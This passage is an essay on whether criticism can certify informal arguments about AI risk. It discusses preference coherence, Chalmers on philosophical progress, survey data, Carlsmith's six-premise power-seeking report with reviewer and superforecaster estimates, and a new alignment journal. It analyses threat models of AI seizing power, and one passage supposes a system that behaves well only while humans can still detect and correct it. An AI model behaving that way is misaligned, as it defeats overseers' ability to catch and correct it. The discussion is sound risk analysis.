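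Thornley found the weak premise in the coherence dispute by reading theorems carefully, and nobody needed an experiment to refute the conjecture about games. But whether actual AI systems have preferential gaps is partly an empirical question. *Utility Engineering* (2025) mainly asks language models which of two outcomes they prefer and fits utilities to the answers. This method needs care, because a model that must always pick one option cannot report that it is unable to rank them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same complaint about the data that developers collect from people to align AI systems. Thornley's extra dollar suggests a better test. If a model seems to have no preference between two outcomes, researchers can improve one slightly and see whether its choices change.

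### What cheap proofs would change

AI can now prove many theorems faster than people can read them. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* (2026), an essay by a researcher in the field, asks how much this will help make AI safe. At a conference on the mathematics of alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had questioned whether anyone's plan for safe AI was held up by an unsolved mathematical problem. The essay concedes that nobody has explained how even a machine that could prove any provable theorem would lead to safe superintelligence.

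The essay argues that these researchers spend so much time on mathematics mostly because they are "scrying", or staring hard at one thing in the hope of learning about another, as fortune-tellers do with a crystal ball. On this view, MIRI's researchers studied logical induction to become less confused about agents that are part of the world they reason about, not to build it into an AI system. Modelling is more direct. Someone who models how neural networks learn can make predictions and test them. A scryer has no such test, and may become so absorbed in a beautiful problem that they forget its original purpose. The essay calls this "nerdsnipe" and considers agent foundations especially prone to it.

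The essay considers three kinds of mathematical oracle:

- A yes-or-no oracle reports whether a conjecture has a proof. It could help people find out which definitions lead to interesting theorems, but the essay's author doubts that having verdicts on all their existing conjectures would speed up their work very much. Their ideas for new conjectures come from the proofs of old ones.
- A proof oracle supplies the proofs as well. This would be considerably more useful, although researchers who only read proofs would get less practice in thinking than those who write them.
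- A textbook oracle writes a good textbook on any mathematical topic. The author expects this to help most, having gained many concepts for thinking about intelligence from a textbook on computational complexity without doing much research in that area.

The ranking is one researcher's guess, but it fits the field's history. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was valuable even to people who learned only that the hypothesis was true, because other results had assumed it. In the coherence dispute, people would have learned nothing new from confirmation that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was true. A commenter on the essay adds that mathematicians often pose famous problems in the hope that solving them will require a new theory, and a machine that solves one by standard methods may not produce one.

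Sometimes the theorem itself would be useful. FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch showed that two versions with a limit on proof length also cooperate once the limit is high enough, but nobody has worked out in general how high it must be. Levine lists a closely related question as an open problem, and notes that a good answer would turn "a possibility theorem into a budget". If an AI system proved such a bound, designers would know whether it is practical for programs to cooperate this way.

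Making proofs easier to obtain could also help people who are arguing about concepts, because a proof checker requires an exact statement. For years writers repeated the claim about dominated strategies without turning it into a precise conjecture. Once somebody did, the counterexample took only a few lines. If researchers could have received an answer overnight, one of them might have formalised the claim much sooner. They would still have had to decide whether a capable AI system would ever refuse a bet just because it might lose.

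## Whether criticism can certify an informal argument

People mostly use ordinary prose to discuss how capable AI systems would behave, and other people criticise what they write. No proof checker can settle the question. When competent mathematicians check a proof and find no mistake, that is good evidence that the proof is correct. It is less clear what we learn when critics find no mistake in a prose argument. Philosophers have the longest experience of this, having criticised each other's arguments for more than two thousand years.

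### How far philosophers agree

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. Philosophy's big questions include whether there is a god, whether we have free will, and how the mind relates to the body. Chalmers measures convergence by how much agreement on an answer grows over a period. He counts only questions that were big when the period began, because people tend to stop calling a question big once they have settled it.

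Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is that agreement on the big questions has increased less in philosophy than in the hard sciences. The second is that, if so, agreement on the *true* answers has also increased less. The second premise could be false if scientists had mostly converged on errors, but Chalmers thinks that unlikely, so the argument depends mainly on how much philosophers agree.

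For a rough comparison, he takes the 23 problems that Hilbert set in 1900. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

Surveys provide better evidence. In 2009 David Bourget and Chalmers sent 30 multiple-choice questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly English-speaking, and 47% replied. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from a wider range of departments, and 1,785 completed the survey. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 others. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards the leading answer.

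| Question | Leading answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 82% | 80% |
| God | There is none | 73% | 67% |
| Free will | It is compatible with determinism | 59% | 59% |
| Mind | It is physical | 57% | 52% |
| Morality | There are moral facts | 56% | 62% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 31% | 39% |

The two columns do not show how opinion changed, because the 2020 figures cover a broader group and exclude people who skipped a question or did not know the topic. When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments, the largest shift on any answer in eleven years was 7.5 percentage points. Among people who took part both times, most shifts were under two points.

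The terms of Newcomb's problem are strikingly exact. A predictor with an excellent record has already filled a closed box. It put in $1 million if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking only the closed one. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million. Both observations are correct, and philosophers have known them for decades but still disagree about which should guide the choice.

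Chalmers thinks mathematicians can reach surprising conclusions from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, whereas philosophical arguments for strong conclusions almost always need a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. Someone who dislikes the conclusion works backwards until they find such a premise, and then defends a subtler version of their original view. Critics therefore eliminate crude versions of a theory but rarely the theory itself, and the usual result is what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". He considers several explanations, including verbal confusion, professional incentives and limits of the human mind. He thinks all of them may be partly right, but that nobody has yet explained why these questions are so hard to settle.

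### Progress without consensus

Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes progress. Philosophers have agreed on many smaller claims, especially negative ones, and they understand the arguments on the big questions much better than their predecessors did. He quotes Timothy Williamson's remark that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. In the 2020 survey, 42% of respondents thought there had been a lot of philosophical progress, 47% a little and 4% none.

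Another common reply is that questions leave philosophy once they are answered. Physics, psychology and logic all grew out of it once people had found reliable methods for them, so the questions left behind are bound to look intractable. Chalmers agrees that this explains part of the pattern, but points out that psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body. In an exchange described on OUPblog, David Papineau says that progress is slow because the questions are hard, while Carlos Fraenkel objects that today's philosophers are asking different questions from those of the past. The OUPblog essay is optimistic about progress.

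The optimists are probably right about progress, but certification requires more than progress. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that professional philosophers divide up their work much as scientists do, which seems to presuppose that they rely on each other's findings. Yet many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question on expert testimony. A philosopher who cites a theory of free will can expect to have to defend it, unlike a number theorist who cites a theorem about primes.

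### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Arguments about the dangers of AI face similar difficulties. One of the most carefully stated is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The report focuses on what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

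His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
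4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy invited a range of people to review the report, and Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews with his responses. Later the company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Carlsmith gives their results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The ranges below leave out ambiguous answers and reviewers' answers to reworded premises.

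| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Harder to make safe | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

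These answers date from 2021 to 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so they are not a guide to the risk now. They still show what expert criticism did for a carefully written argument.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Daniel Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, and the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, over three million times lower. Their estimates for the individual premises show where this gap comes from. They nearly agreed that APS systems would be feasible (77% and 75%), and both gave 98% to the final premise. But Kokotajlo's probability that safe systems would be much harder to build was 750 times Thorstad's, and his probability that humanity would permanently lose power was 190 times Thorstad's. Thorstad wanted a better argument that agents with many different goals would all seek power, and doubted that humans would lose power permanently. Kokotajlo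 expected people to get few useful warnings and respond badly to them.

The reviews usefully showed where the two sides disagree, but did not bring them to agreement. The superforecasters also found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. After reading their reviews, Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change his estimate much. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on such distant questions, where their record is less proven. He was also less inclined to defer to them on the last premise, which he thought was largely a question of ethics.

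The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and people worried about AI risk to find their "cruxes", the questions whose answers would most change their minds. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups had largely different cruxes. The worried group's cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Settling one group's questions would therefore often leave the other unpersuaded. Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually agree on which line is in dispute, and settling that line will satisfy both sides.

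### The six conditions applied to prose

Agreement about a proof is strong evidence because of six features of how people check it. Informal arguments have some of these features, but usually in a weaker form.

The first is that readers share their starting points, including what the words mean. One superforecaster gave two different forecasts because "strategic awareness", the third property of APS systems, could mean two things. The group gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Carlsmith says that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but questions whether the definitions differ enough to explain the gap. Mathematicians who disagree about whether 1 is prime can agree on a definition and carry on. It is harder to agree on an exact meaning for a phrase like "much harder". Carlsmith would have liked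 more exact premises, but warns that very exact ones can leave out some of the scenarios that worry people.

Critics can check an argument like Carlsmith's one premise at a time, as they can a proof, but they may disagree about what the steps should be. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have listed what must go right for us to reach safety. Nate Soares had made a similar objection. This choice can greatly change the estimated risk. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the probability of catastrophe is about 26%. If safety instead requires six things to go right, with the same probabilities, the probability of not reaching safety is about 74%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so someone still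 has to judge which list describes the world better.

Carlsmith warned that adding premises tends to push the final figure down, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Kokotajlo shared this worry. His six answers multiply to about 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, and thought this was far too confident.

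Transferability, the third condition, requires that the text alone can convince an expert. Carlsmith's report did not convince Thorstad, nor did the superforecasters' reviews convince Carlsmith. When the text isn't enough, people rely on the author's record. Carlsmith suspects that good forecasters' main advantage may lie in how they weigh considerations, which may not be visible in what they write. If so, they are a little like De Toffoli's imaginary Gianna, whose mathematical hunches are nearly always right but give other people nothing to check.

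Counterexamples also have less force against informal arguments than against theorems. Some writers argue that humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than us might decide ours. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. This refutes the rule that more intelligent species control less intelligent ones. But someone can reply that the rule applies only above a certain level of intelligence, or only to species that also have technology. Mathematicians also repair theorems after a counterexample, as they did with Euler's formula, but they then have to prove the new version, whereas a reworded informal claim usually only has to sound plausible.

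Even the best counterexamples in philosophy fail to convince some people. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that knowledge is not the same as justified true belief. Suppose you glance at a clock that happened to stop exactly twelve hours ago. You believe the right time, and with good reason, but most philosophers would say you do not know it. Chalmers cites whether knowledge is justified true belief as a question on which philosophers have largely converged. Yet when Bourget and Chalmers put it to a random group of their survey respondents in 2020, 23% accepted or leaned towards that definition, although they could have chosen a different analysis or answered that there is none.

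The checkers should also be at least partly independent. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had more varied opinions, but they all worked from the same six premises, and an important omission from that list could mislead them all in the same direction. Similarly, about 80% of the philosophers who completed the 2020 survey described their tradition as analytic, so shared training may partly explain any agreement among them.

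Finally, people who reuse a flawed prose argument rarely run into a contradiction that exposes the flaw, as people who reuse a false theorem may. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, while noting that they are not identical. It pairs his third premise with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with ours, but that premise is about how hard it is to build one kind of system compared with another. A reader could treat evidence for the review's claim as evidence for Carlsmith's premise without seeing any sign of the mistake.

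### What critics can establish

Criticism of informal arguments is still useful. Critics can show that two claims contradict each other, that a conclusion doesn't follow, or that an argument depends on an unstated premise. Thornley did the last of these with the assumption of complete preferences. Such findings are often as conclusive as a mathematical proof. The example of the mice shows that the rule about intelligence is false, whatever rule replaces it.

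Carlsmith's reviewers found several gaps of this kind. Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people would voluntarily hand power to AI systems. Lifland pointed out that somebody might release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to use. Carlsmith acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false, so the product of their probabilities is only a lower bound on his estimate of the risk.

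People can also make part of an argument formal. Carlsmith's multiplication is a small example, since the rules of probability guarantee the result if the six figures are right. Turner and colleagues went further by proving theorems about optimal policies. People then only have to argue about what the theorems imply for real systems, which is the subject of Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

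Surviving criticism does not certify an informal argument. Philosophers have criticised the main theories of free will for centuries, and several incompatible ones have survived. If four theories contradict each other, at most one is true, so their average chance of being true is at most one in four. Survival shows that nobody has found a decisive objection, but decisive objections are so rare that this is weak evidence that an argument is right. When Carlsmith gives a premise a probability of 40%, it is hard even to imagine a decisive objection.

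Philosophy also bears on Longino's account of objectivity. Philosophers have journals and seminars for criticism, and they often revise their views in response to it. They may fall short of Longino's conditions in other ways, but meeting them more fully would probably not settle Newcomb's problem.

### Waiting for evidence

One response is to demand that arguments be tested against reality. Physicists disagree in prose too, but an experiment can settle the matter. Carlsmith takes this demand seriously. He suspects that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

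Evidence about the six premises of Carlsmith's argument will tend to arrive in order. People are already learning whether powerful AI systems are feasible and whether companies want to build them. They may learn from smaller failures, or "warning shots", how hard it is to make such systems safe, and Carlsmith expects a good number of these failures. But by the time anyone could observe that humanity had permanently lost power, it would be too late to act. Thorstad and Kokotajlo disagreed strongly about the premise that this loss of power would happen.

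Present systems may also be a poor guide to future ones. A system that wanted power might behave well for as long as humans could still detect and correct it, so good behaviour now would not show that it was safe. A sceptic can fairly complain that this makes the argument hard to refute, but good behaviour is still some evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a system is dangerous, that half of all dangerous systems would fail a test, and that safe systems always pass. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 25%. But the figure of one half is itself a guess, and people who disagree about the risk will probably disagree about that too.

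So neither side can just wait for the facts. Experiments on current systems can change people's estimates, but someone still has to argue, in prose, that the results will hold for more capable systems.

### The Alignment Journal

Researchers have recently tried to organise this kind of criticism better. The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October. It publishes work on understanding and steering AI systems, especially ideas that might apply to future superintelligent ones. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. It can be a theorem, an experimental test of a principled claim, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors want more refutations of published results, and even failed attempts to formalise an idea if the authors can explain what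 went wrong.

Eight senior editors decide what to publish. They include Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Seven senior researchers advise them, including Paul Christiano and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

The Alignment Journal's founders want reviewers to read more carefully than busy academics often do, so they plan to pay them, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one proposal, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the "reviewer abstract", a short public review that sets out the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats and says who would benefit from reading it. Reviewers stay anonymous during review, but the journal publishes their names by default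 if it accepts the paper. Authors who cannot accept the abstract's wording can withdraw their paper.

Much of this would help with the weaknesses of informal criticism. Readers of an ordinary journal usually learn only that it accepted a paper, whereas readers of a reviewer abstract learn what the reviewers doubted. The journal also seeks reviewers from neighbouring fields, who are less likely to share the authors' assumptions. But anyone can volunteer to review a paper, and the people most likely to volunteer are those who already care about the topic, which could make reviewers less independent.

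AI may help with part of the work. The organisers of a large conference, AAAI-26, added an AI-written review to each of 22,977 submissions. According to the Alignment Journal's plans, survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest advantages in finding technical errors. But the AI reviewers were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, and about half of the human reviewers who responded said the AI reviews missed things a person would have caught. The journal intends to show its reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions.

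The journal requires that an article's claims be "worthy of belief", that its proofs be correct and its arguments sound. Reviewers can check this for a theorem. For a conceptual argument, they can check that the terms keep the same meaning, that the conclusion follows, and that the author has answered the serious objections or admitted them. But their failure to refute a disputed premise does not establish that it is true. The founders seem to recognise this, since their plans state that reviewers who recommend a paper for publication do not necessarily endorse it.

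A reviewer of Carlsmith's report could confirm that his six figures multiply to about 5% and that he warned readers about the bias in multiplying them, but not that the third figure should be 40% rather than Thorstad's 0.1%. The reviewer could still tell readers, in an abstract printed beside Carlsmith's own, that the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.
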